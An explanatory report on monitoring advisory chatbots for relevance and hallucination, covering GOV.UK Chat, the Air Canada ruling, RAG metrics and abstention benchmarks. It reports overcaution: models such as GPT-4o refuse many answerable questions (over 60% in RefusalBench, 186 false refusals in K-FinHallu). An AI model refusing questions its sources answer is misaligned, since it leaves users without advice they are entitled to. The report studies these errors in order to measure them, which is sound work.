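# Monitoring advisory chatbots for relevance and hallucination

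## How an advisory chatbot works and what monitoring adds

An advisory chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language, and its users act on the answers. Tax offices, banks, clinics and farm services run them. A parent might ask which childcare scheme to apply for, or a farmer might ask how long to wait between spraying and harvest. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge quantities of text to produce plausible new text. An LLM writes fluently whether or not the content is right, so readers can't tell from the style whether an answer is correct. Monitoring means continually tracking, while the public is using the chatbot, how often its answers miss the question, how often the sources fail to support them, and which parts of the answers are wrong.

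Whatever the operator calls the service, a chatbot is advisory when its users do not already know the answer, are about to act on it, and often have no practical way to check it. Many do not try to check. The price-comparison company Uswitch found that 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). That was a commercial survey about chatbots in general, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale. Trust in the operator can make users less cautious. When the British government first tried out a chatbot on about 1,000 invited users, some dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the government's website, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

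### One question through GOV.UK Chat

That early trial grew into GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services in the United Kingdom. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit that runs the GOV.UK website, has published an unusual amount about how the chatbot works. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a document collection and the model answers from them. GDS keeps the collection current and relies on the search to find the right page, rather than training the model on its guidance.

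*GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 transparency record from the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes how the chatbot handles a question such as "How can I apply for free childcare?", an example GDS uses in its own screenshots. Ordinary software first scans the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. A question that passes goes into a database. An LLM also checks it for a "jailbreak", an attempt to trick the system into producing something it should not.

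In the next step, routing, an LLM classifies what the user wants (a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that government guidance can answer) and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. The childcare question is a plain request for information, so it goes on to retrieval. A routing mistake can leave the parent with no answer to a question the guidance covers.

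GDS filters a collection of more than 700,000 pages down to roughly 100,000, then splits these at their headings into about 700,000 chunks for its search index. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the question the same way and looks for the closest chunks. It then re-ranks them, giving more weight to some document types and to current material (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, a message updates the index. If the search still returns a page about a different scheme, an answer that matches its sources can still mislead the parent.

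The chunks go to the model with their page descriptions and headings attached. GDS uses Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, and the pilot version ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The model's instructions are to answer only from the guidance and to cite what it uses. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, the model gives a partial answer and points to the nearest relevant page. The model can still fail to follow its instructions, for example by inventing a condition or leaving out one that the guidance contains.

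Before the parent sees anything, another LLM call checks the draft against a numbered list of rules. It returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the draft broke. An answer that passes appears on the parent's phone with links to its source pages and a reminder to check them. The whole process took 10.7 seconds on average in GDS's testing.

In the last step, which the parent never sees, the service stores the question, the answer and the details of each model response for 12 months. GDS staff with permission can read and analyse this log, which is the starting point for monitoring. An operator designing a new log should also record the retrieved chunks, the model version and the state of the index at that moment. Without them, a reviewer can see that an answer was wrong but will struggle to tell which step went wrong.

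### What the pilots measured

GDS set six criteria for a good answer and required every change to the system to improve at least one without harming the others:

- groundedness: the answer strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved
- relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK sources
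- factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers stay consistent
- reputational safety: the system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that would damage trust

An answer can address the question and still be false, or follow its sources word for word but omit the exception that applies to the user. GDS measures "factual accuracy" against what GOV.UK has published, so an answer that repeats an out-of-date page counts as accurate.

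GDS measures all this through what it calls three pillars. Automated evaluation runs the system on prepared questions and scores the results, partly with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output. In manual evaluation, experts read real conversations, and red teams deliberately attack the system to find its weaknesses. Automated live monitoring tracks the service in use and flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review.

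Most of the evidence comes from two public pilots, whose counts appear in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, a little under 5% of the total. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions inside the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, half of the total. A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates the second pilot to October 2025. The safeguards stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts that users made across the two pilots.

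The main result is 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers together, and they count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that GDS applies to published content. GDS notes that an "inaccurate" answer often answers only part of the question. The remaining 10% therefore includes both harmless omissions and mistakes that could cost someone money, and GDS published the figure without separating the two or giving a margin of error. An operator cannot use an accuracy score of this kind to work out how many people the service might hurt.

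The system also answered 88% of in-scope questions and declined the other 12%, which it was supposed to be able to answer. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gave, about 79 in 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). These figures come from the operator, though outsiders have also tested the service's answers on tax.

GDS switched the chatbot on for app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, roughly 300 a day, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed at the same level live as in the pilot. Use could still grow considerably, since the app had 563,000 registered users at launch, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully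 integrated into GOV.UK app*, and any of them who signed in could opt in to the chatbot.

### Tests, guardrails and monitoring

Before launch, teams test the chatbot by comparing its output with answers that people prepared in advance. GDS's tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs a dataset of inputs through the chatbot and compares the results with the expected outputs. A team can repeat this after every change to see immediately whether a score went up or down.

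A guardrail checks a draft before the user sees it and can block it. GDS decided in 2024 to add one for answers, after red teams exposed problems that the developers thought they could not fix by rewording the model's instructions. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's note on the decision, compares making a separate model call for each rule with making a single call for all of them. Separate calls are more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. The rules that *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives as examples concern personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. An otherwise acceptable answer with the wrong application deadline would break none of these rules. Guardrails also have to be quick, because the user is waiting. GDS would like to show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its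 safety checks.

Monitoring checks live traffic, usually after the answer has been sent. That is too late for the first person who gets a wrong answer, but it leaves time to run slow checks, consult a human expert, or compare this week's ten thousand answers about tax with last week's. Monitoring produces two kinds of signal. A flag marks one answer whose score on an automated check has crossed a threshold. An alarm indicates that the error rate of the whole service, or of one topic, has changed. The automated check is called a detector, and the same detector can serve as a guardrail or a monitor depending on when it runs and whether it can block an answer.

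Measuring answers in live traffic is harder than measuring them on a test set, mainly because nobody has worked out in advance what the chatbot should write. A grader has to find the guidance, interpret it for the user's circumstances and then judge the answer, and experts who can do that are scarce. Test sets also go out of date when a budget changes a tax threshold, a new benefit opens or the operator switches to a newer model. An LLM can also respond differently to the same question on two occasions, so one good answer doesn't guarantee the next.

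There is little settled practice for monitoring these systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. Practitioners said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, were often unsure what to measure, and had trouble scaling up human review as fast as the systems it was meant to cover. Human review also raises privacy concerns, because the logs a reviewer needs to read may contain things the user would not want anyone to read.

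Users are little help in finding errors, because people who know enough to spot a mistake would seldom have needed to ask. A low number of complaints may therefore mean either that there are few errors or that nobody has noticed them. Satisfaction scores have the same weakness. In GDS's first trial, nearly 70% of survey respondents called the answers useful, but GDS judged that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. In the later app pilot, the figure was 73%. The samples were small (157 and 45 responses, respectively), so the comparison is weak, but it gives no reason to think that users' ratings follow accuracy closely.

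### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

In a Canadian case, a chatbot's error went unnoticed by the airline for months until a customer reported it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the refund within a week, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent in a screenshot, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem for correction.

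In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline was not liable for what its chatbot told people. It held that Air Canada had to take reasonable care to ensure that statements anywhere on its website were accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. This was a small-claims ruling, and the airline filed neither the contract terms it relied on nor any description of its chatbot. The ruling leaves open how far a well-drafted disclaimer might protect an operator. Still, an operator that has to show reasonable care will want records of what it checked and when.

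Explicit legal duties to monitor are taking effect more slowly. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and requires the organisations that deploy them to monitor how they run. As of December 2026, neither duty applies. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, education and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A chatbot that only explains published rules may well fall outside the high-risk list, but one that also helps a bank decide on loans probably would not. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people that they are dealing with a machine, have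 applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT, but they do not require anyone to measure errors. In the United States, Rao and colleagues cite a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, for the continuous monitoring requirements on federal agencies.

### Precision and recall

A detector can miss wrong answers and flag good ones. For example, a hypothetical service gives 10,000 answers a day, and 3% of them contain a serious error, meaning one that could cause a user who relies on the answer to lose money or rights, miss a deadline, or suffer harm to their health. The service's detector flags 80% of the answers with a serious error and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

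| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No serious error | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of seriously wrong answers that the detector flags, here 240 out of 300, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are seriously wrong, here 240 out of 725, or about 33%. A reviewer who checks the day's flags will therefore find nothing seriously wrong in about two out of three, and 60 users will get a seriously wrong answer that the detector missed.

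Accuracy is a misleading summary of the detector's performance. The detector classifies 9,455 of the 10,000 answers correctly (94.55%), but a useless detector that never flagged anything would score 97%.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of answers with a serious error, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good answers that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

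With *p* at 3%, this gives the 33% above. If the operator improves the chatbot until only 1% of answers contain a serious error, and leaves the detector unchanged, then out of 10,000 answers the detector flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Precision drops to about 14%, and the detector seems worse to the reviewers although only the chatbot has changed.

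## Whether the answer addresses the question

The Government Digital Service puts the relevance of answers and the handling of out-of-scope questions under a single criterion. Developers of RAG systems also use "relevance" for the match between a question and the passages the search returns. If an operator combines these three measures into one score, a fall in the score alone won't show whether to fix the search, the model's instructions or the rules about which topics the service covers.

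### Passages, answers and scope

Passage relevance is how well the search results match the question. If a parent asks about free childcare and the search returns a page about school meals, the fault lies in the search, or in the collection if it has no page on childcare. Answer relevance is how well the answer addresses the question, whether or not the answer is true. If the search finds the childcare page but the model writes about another topic from that page, the fault lies in how the model wrote the answer. Scope is whether the question is one the service is meant to handle, and mistakes about scope usually come from routing.

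A passage can be on topic and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient only if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. In an example from *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026), someone asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director and another mentions an award the film won, but neither gives the director's birth year. The search always returns its closest matches, even when the collection doesn't contain the answer, so the results alone don't show that the answer is missing.

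Crude checks of passage relevance miss this gap. Chen and colleagues tested how well word overlap between question and passage separates answerable from unanswerable questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, word overlap scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were about unrelated subjects, but only 0.573 when people had written them about the passage itself. A tax office's chatbot is closer to the second case, since its pages share much of their vocabulary. The same researchers built a small scorer that reads only the question and the passages. It averaged 0.837 across six datasets, against 0.784 for a frontier model, and takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so an operator could run something like it on every question.

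A chatbot can get its scope wrong by turning away a question it exists to answer or by taking on one the operator never meant it to handle. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a chatbot for scientists who submit molecular structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Before the chatbot searches the documentation, a quick model call screens each message, letting through questions about submissions and declining sales pitches and job applications. If a question passes the screen but the documentation doesn't cover it, the chatbot is supposed to say so.

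*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 open-weight models refused in-scope questions and accepted off-topic ones when instructed to act as 21 different specialised assistants. In English, Gemma-3 27B accepted 73.7% of in-scope questions and refused 94.2% of plainly off-topic ones, so it would turn away about a quarter of legitimate questions. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.6% and refused 69.7%, so it would answer almost a third of the off-topic questions. The paper combines the acceptance and refusal rates using a harmonic mean, which leans towards the lower figure. Applied to these percentages, it gives 82.7 for Gemma and 82.0 for Llama, so two assistants with opposite faults score nearly the same. The off-topic questions came from a general-knowledge exam, which makes them easier to spot than questions that fall just outside a service's remit.

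### Scoring an answer by reconstructing the question

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems that includes a widely copied automatic measure of answer relevance. The measure assumes that if an answer fits the question, it should be possible to reconstruct the question from the answer alone. It needs no reference answer, so it can run on live traffic.

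1. A language model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it would fit. The default is three, according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a page of the toolkit's documentation.
2. An embedding model converts the user's question *q* and each generated question *q*ᵢ into lists of numbers.
3. Software computes the cosine similarity between *q* and each *q*ᵢ. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and it approaches 1 as their directions converge.
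4. The score is the mean of these similarities:

answer relevance = [sim(*q*, *q*₁) + sim(*q*, *q*₂) + … + sim(*q*, *q*ₙ)] / *n*

Suppose a parent asks how to apply for free childcare and the chatbot explains the application. The model generates three questions about applying, and their similarities to the parent's question are 0.96, 0.90 and 0.81 (the figures in this example are invented). The score is the mean, 2.67 / 3 = 0.89. If the chatbot had explained who qualifies instead, the generated questions would be about eligibility. With similarities of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62, the score would be 0.66.

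The scale has no natural pass mark. In an example from Ragas, a direct answer with the right date for the first Super Bowl scores only 0.917. Scores also depend on the embedding model, so an operator has to grade some of its chatbot's answers to find out what a good score is.

The measure also mixes answer relevance with completeness, by design. If someone asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer gives only the location, all the generated questions will be about location and the score will drop. A low score can therefore mean that the answer is off topic or that it is incomplete.

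Es and colleagues tested the measure on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once normally and once in a deliberately incomplete way, and human annotators chose the more relevant answer. The measure matched their choice in 78% of cases. When the researchers instead asked ChatGPT to score each answer from 0 to 10, its scores matched the annotators' choice in 52% of cases, little better than chance. The 52% result is weak evidence against today's LLM judges, because the model dates from 2023 and the researchers broke ties at random. The test also compared complete answers with incomplete ones, so it shows little about how well the measure detects an answer to the wrong question.

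### Rubrics and expert ratings

An LLM judge or a person can instead grade answers against a rubric that describes what each mark means. Some judges are given no such descriptions. *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), which compares search methods for scientific questions, uses a judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, clarity and other qualities, but the judge's prompt defines none of them. This makes a relevance mark of 3 hard to interpret.

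Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, wrote a description for every mark when testing a RAG system at the telecoms company Orange:

- 5: factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail
- 4: factual, but lacking useful information or padded with unimportant information
- 3: partly correct, or "I don't know" when the answer was available
- 2: factually incorrect
- 1: off-topic

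Two people graded 96 answers this way, and their marks correlated at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The rubric is repeatable, but it combines relevance, truth and abstention in one score, so an average that falls towards 3 could come from small errors or from needless refusals. The bottom two marks are also arguably in the wrong order for a service whose users act on what they read, because users can see that an answer is off-topic but may well act on a false answer to their question.

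Brabant also cautions against trusting an automatic metric just because it correlates with human marks. A metric that measured only how easy each question was would correlate with them, since easy questions tend to get better answers, yet it would give every chatbot the same score. An operator can check for this by running at least two versions of its chatbot on the same questions and seeing whether the metric gives higher scores to the answers people prefer.

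Expert ratings cost more, but an expert can look up the right answer first. In *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), seven doctors evaluated a chatbot that quotes lines from the clinical guidelines of University College London Hospital. Each doctor first found the answer in the guideline, then rated the chatbot's response as very relevant, relevant or irrelevant, and rated its completeness on a separate scale.

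On set questions, such as the first-line treatment for pericarditis, the doctors rated 84.6% of responses very relevant and none irrelevant. When they read a patient scenario and asked their own questions, they rated only 43.8% very relevant, 50.0% relevant and one response irrelevant. The study's overall figure of about 73% very relevant combines 39 ratings on set questions with 16 on the doctors' own questions, a count inferred from the percentages. Sixteen ratings are too few to measure the drop precisely, but an operator should expect one because live users write their own questions.

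The doctors also rated answers as relevant despite a lot of padding. Across the set questions, the chatbot retrieved every guideline line in the experts' reference answers, but on average only 43% of the lines it quoted were in those answers. For the guideline on hot, swollen joints, the share was 10%. A doctor can skim past the extra lines, but a patient might not know which line to follow.

### Where relevance scores mislead

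A high relevance score is not evidence of accuracy, because a fluent false answer can score as high as a true one. If an answer gave the year of the first Super Bowl as 1976 instead of 1967, a model could still reconstruct the original question from it. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a direct but wrong answer to his question about bereavement fares.

A chatbot that correctly asks for clarification tends to score low. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot "What's the fee?" and the chatbot asks which account the customer means. The questions reconstructed from that reply will be about account types, so they won't closely match the original. A chatbot that guesses the account and states a fee will probably score better.

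Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, tested models on 666 conversations across six subject areas, including banking. The models did consistently badly on ambiguous questions because they tended to assume a plausible meaning and answer that instead of asking. The researchers took these cases out of their usual metrics and wrote a separate judge that checks only whether a response asks for clarification. It was right on 96.2% of 80 responses. "I can't answer because I don't have your location" doesn't count as asking for clarification, because the response never asks for the location.

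Some answers fit the words of a question but miss what the user needs. For example, a customer asks how to close a savings account, and the chatbot lists the correct steps. But the customer only wanted to withdraw some money, and closing the account forfeits a year's interest. The answer would probably score well on the Ragas measure and with an LLM judge, and an expert who saw only that exchange might also approve it. The customer's next message may show the problem, so reviewers should read some whole conversations.

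Follow-up questions cause problems earlier, during search. "And for my son?" is unclear without the previous turns, and 45.7% of the questions that Rosenthal and colleagues used to test search depended on context in this way. Given only the latest message, their best search method found 39% of the relevant passages for these questions in its top five results. When a model first rewrote the message as a self-contained question, the figure rose to 52%.

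The relevance score should also use the rewritten question. Otherwise, it will compare the generated questions with "And for my son?". The operator should log both the original and rewritten questions, because the rewrite can introduce errors. If it gives the son's age as 5 when the parent had said 17, the answer may match the rewritten question perfectly and still be useless to the parent.

### Abstention and its two errors

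A chatbot abstains when it declines to answer. Abstention is right when the sources lack the answer and wrong when they contain it. A false refusal declines a question that the sources answer, and a false acceptance answers a question that they do not. The two rates have different denominators:

false refusal rate = answerable questions refused / all answerable questions

false acceptance rate = unanswerable questions answered / all unanswerable questions

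Relevance scores often penalise all refusals, including correct ones. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation of the Ragas measure, scores an answer 0 if the model marks it as noncommittal every time it generates a question. The judge in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* gives a refusal 0 on every quality, including clarity. A chatbot that correctly declines to answer therefore scores below one that invents an answer, and tuning the chatbot to raise its average score will make it less cautious.

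Chen and colleagues measured both errors in 12 open models, all small or medium-sized by current standards. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, then gave it 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 without. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
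| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

In this group, models that answered fewer unanswerable questions generally refused more answerable ones, but Phi-4 did better than Qwen3-14B on both measures.

Larger models can err heavily toward refusing. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused but refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. They had added slight uncertainties to the answerable questions to provoke needless refusals, so the model would probably refuse fewer in ordinary use.

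In the test, models also had to give a reason for refusing, such as missing information, contradictory sources, an ambiguous question or a false premise. GPT-4o chose the right reason only 54.1% of the time. The reason matters to users because they can rephrase an ambiguous question but need to ask elsewhere if the guidance doesn't cover their case.

Passages that are on topic but insufficient can lead to more wrong answers than no passages. Chen and colleagues cite a result from Joren and colleagues in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Even so, the leading models that Joren and colleagues tested answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient, sometimes from what they had learned in training. An answer counted as a false acceptance can therefore be correct, but it is still a fault in an advisory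 service because the user has no source to check and the model's knowledge may be out of date.

Reviewers also have to decide whether to judge a declined question against the passages the search retrieved or the whole collection. If the collection contains the answer but the search missed it, the chatbot is right to decline given the passages it had, but it has still failed the user. The operator should record this as a search fault, which reviewers can recognise only by searching the collection themselves. The Government Digital Service's answer rate of 88% for in-scope questions doesn't show how many of the other 12% began with a failed search.

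### The K-FinHallu benchmark

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, includes abstention in a wider classification of chatbot errors in Korean finance. The first step is to check whether the conversation and the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question.

| Enough to answer? | Error type | What happens |
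|---|---|---|
| Yes | Contradictory | The response conflicts with a passage or an earlier turn, for example by changing an interest rate or dropping the word "only" |
| Yes | Unverifiable | The response adds a detail or opinion that the passages do not support |
| Yes | Irrelevance | The response may use facts from the passages, but they do not answer the question |
| Yes | False refusal | The chatbot declines to answer |
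| No | False acceptance | The chatbot answers anyway |

If the chatbot has too little information to answer and declines, that is a true refusal and the correct behaviour. Cho and colleagues call all five errors hallucinations, which is too broad a use of the word, since a refusal presents nothing as fact. All five also occurred in a financial chatbot already in service.

The researchers built the benchmark by using GPT-4o to generate both sides of 202 error-free conversations based on Korean financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each produced versions with one error per conversation, mostly by changing a few words. For false refusals, the researchers replaced a good answer with a stock refusal. For false acceptances, they kept the answer but replaced its supporting passages with similar ones that lacked the evidence. People reviewed every altered turn. The benchmark has 808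 samples, half of which contain an error.

Twelve off-the-shelf models then served as detectors. When asked only whether a response contained an error, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall, with recall of 83.9% and precision of 88.3%. That precision depends on half the samples containing errors. The results imply that the model wrongly flagged about 11% of the good responses, so if only 3% of a service's answers contained such errors, its precision would be about 19%.

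Irrelevance was harder to detect when Gemini had inserted it than when GPT-4o had. GPT-4o's answers tended to drift clearly off topic, while Gemini substituted neighbouring facts from the same document, such as the date a regulation took effect when the customer had asked when monitoring would begin. GPT-5 caught 82% of GPT-4o's irrelevant answers but only 41% of Gemini's. An operator that tests a detector only on obviously off-topic answers will overestimate how well the detector works.

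Refusals were the weakest point. In a harder version of the task, detectors sorted responses into faithful answers, hallucinations, false refusals and true refusals:

| Detector | False refusals recognised | True refusals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with reasons | 65.4% | 84.6% |

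The test has only about 50 refusals of each kind, so small differences mean little, but the large ones show a pattern. Cho and colleagues conclude that the commercial models tend to treat refusal itself as a bad sign, while several open models put nearly all refusals into one category. A detector with either tendency does well on one kind of refusal and badly on the other.

Refusals are also harder to judge than answers because they make no claim about the subject that the detector can look for in the passages. The detector instead has to work out what an answer would look like and then confirm that none of ten similar passages supplies it.

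Training a model to reason in a fixed order helped it recognise false refusals. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on separate examples that included a short written explanation of whether the passages contained an answer, followed by an assessment of the response. This version recognised 65.4% of false refusals, compared with 17.3% for one trained on the labels alone. Instructions for an LLM judge could follow the same order, although the researchers tested it only in training.

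### Which figures to track separately

Two chatbots can need opposite corrections. Cho and colleagues also had two models write their own responses to the benchmark's 404 error-free samples. GPT-4o produced 186 false refusals and 14 false acceptances, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 3 false refusals and 44 false acceptances. An instruction to be more cautious might help Gemini but would probably make GPT-4o refuse more often.

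The same reversal can happen within one service after an update. In this invented example, reviewers grade 1,000 questions each week, 900 of which the sources can answer:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals, out of 900 answerable questions | 70 | 10 |
| False acceptances, out of 100 unanswerable questions | 10 | 70 |
| Correct decisions to answer or decline | 92% | 92% |
| Share of all questions answered | 84% | 96% |

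The false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 70%, and 60 more people have received an answer with no basis in the sources. Yet the share of correct decisions hasn't changed, and the answer rate seems to have improved.

To see such changes, an operator should report these figures separately, each with its own denominator:

- in-scope questions turned away, as a share of in-scope questions
- out-of-scope questions answered, as a share of out-of-scope questions
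- searches that returned insufficient passages, as a share of in-scope questions whose answer is in the collection
- false refusals, as a share of answerable questions
- false acceptances, as a share of unanswerable questions
- answers that miss the question, as a share of answers given, leaving out refusals and requests for clarification
- ambiguous questions answered without clarification, as a share of ambiguous questions

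## Whether the answer is supported, true and complete

To judge whether an answer is supported, true and complete, a checker needs the retrieved passages, the current facts, and some idea of what this user needs to know before acting.

### Grounding and the faithfulness ratio

A statement is grounded if the text supplied to the model supports it. In a RAG system, that text is the set of passages the search returned, so a statement can be ungrounded even if another page in the collection would support it. A checker needs only the answer and those passages, not knowledge of tax law or medicine, so grounding is easier to check automatically than truth or completeness.

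Es and colleagues included a score for it in Ragas, under the name faithfulness. An LLM first splits the answer into short statements. It then goes through them, briefly explains whether the passages support each one, and gives a yes or no. The score is

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a pensioner asks a chatbot about repaying the Winter Fuel Payment, which helps older people in the UK with heating bills. The chatbot finds a real GOV.UK page, *If your income is over £35,000*, and gives an answer with five claims, invented here as an example. HMRC is HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority.

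| Claim in the answer | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|
| HMRC takes the payment back if your total income is over £35,000 | Yes |
| Your partner's income does not count | Yes |
| HMRC usually collects the money through your tax code | Yes |
| You can opt out of receiving the payment | Yes |
| You can subtract your pension contributions from your income first | No |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. The guidance requires people to total their income before any deductions. *Winter fuel payment charge*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, confirms that pension contributions make no difference. A pensioner with an income of £36,000 and contributions of £2,000 who relied on the answer would wrongly expect to keep the money. The ratio gives the false claim the same weight as the one about tax codes, so a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the error matters.

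Es and colleagues tested the score on the Wikipedia questions they had used for their relevance measure. Annotators chose between an answer ChatGPT wrote with the page and one it wrote without. The score matched their choice in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for ChatGPT's own marks out of 10. Because an answer written without the page is easy to detect, the test shows little about whether the method would detect one altered figure in an otherwise faithful answer.

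### Grounding and truth

A factual error is a statement that is false in the world, whatever the sources contain. Grounding and truth can therefore come apart in both directions, as these statements about the Winter Fuel Payment illustrate:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The search returns the current page, and the answer repeats its £35,000 threshold | The search returns a page from before the charge existed, and the answer tells a pensioner on £40,000 that nobody has to repay |
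| Ungrounded | The retrieved passage does not mention partners, but the model adds, correctly, that a partner's income does not count | The model adds that pension contributions reduce the income that counts |

An outdated page is a realistic risk, because HMRC applies the Winter Fuel Payment charge only from 6 April 2025, according to *Income Tax charge on Winter Fuel Payments* (2025). An answer that accurately repeats older guidance gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it is factually wrong. The error comes from the page and is not a hallucination, so rewording the model's instructions won't help, and someone has to correct or remove the page.

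The remark about partners is a hallucination even though it is correct, because the model supplied it from what it learned in training. Operators should count such statements, because the user has no source to check and what the model learned may be wrong on the next question. The Government Digital Service tells its model to ignore its training data, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. Operators can use planted questions to test whether a model is answering from its training.

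General chatbots readily produce statements that are both ungrounded and false when they answer without official text. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared such answers with GOV.UK guidance. Qwen3-32B wrongly listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland in its answer to a pregnant woman. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly gave a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have sent a parent to court unnecessarily.

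Developers disagree about what a model should do when its memory conflicts with the retrieved text. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes a method that weighs the prompt, the passages and the model's memory according to what the user wants, instead of always following the passages. This could prevent some errors when a page is outdated. But the method has a serious drawback for an official service. Staff can find and correct an error on a page, but they may never learn that the model answered from memory when the page was right.

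### Completeness

An answer is complete if it includes every condition, exception and step the user needs to act correctly. A grounded and true answer can still be incomplete. If the chatbot had told the pensioner only that HMRC usually collects the money through the tax code, the answer would have scored 1.0 for faithfulness despite omitting the £35,000 threshold. Removing claims from an answer can't add unsupported ones, so tuning a chatbot for faithfulness alone may make its answers shorter and less useful.

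Omissions are also hard for readers to notice. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests models on Korean court work, one model accepted a summary of a Supreme Court case about a void mortgage contract. The summary gave the right outcome but left out the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view and the evidence it relied on. A reader who hadn't seen the judgment would have had little reason to suspect anything was missing. Experts who know the source do notice omissions. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts assessed answers without any prompting about types of error, and all ten raised some form of incompleteness.

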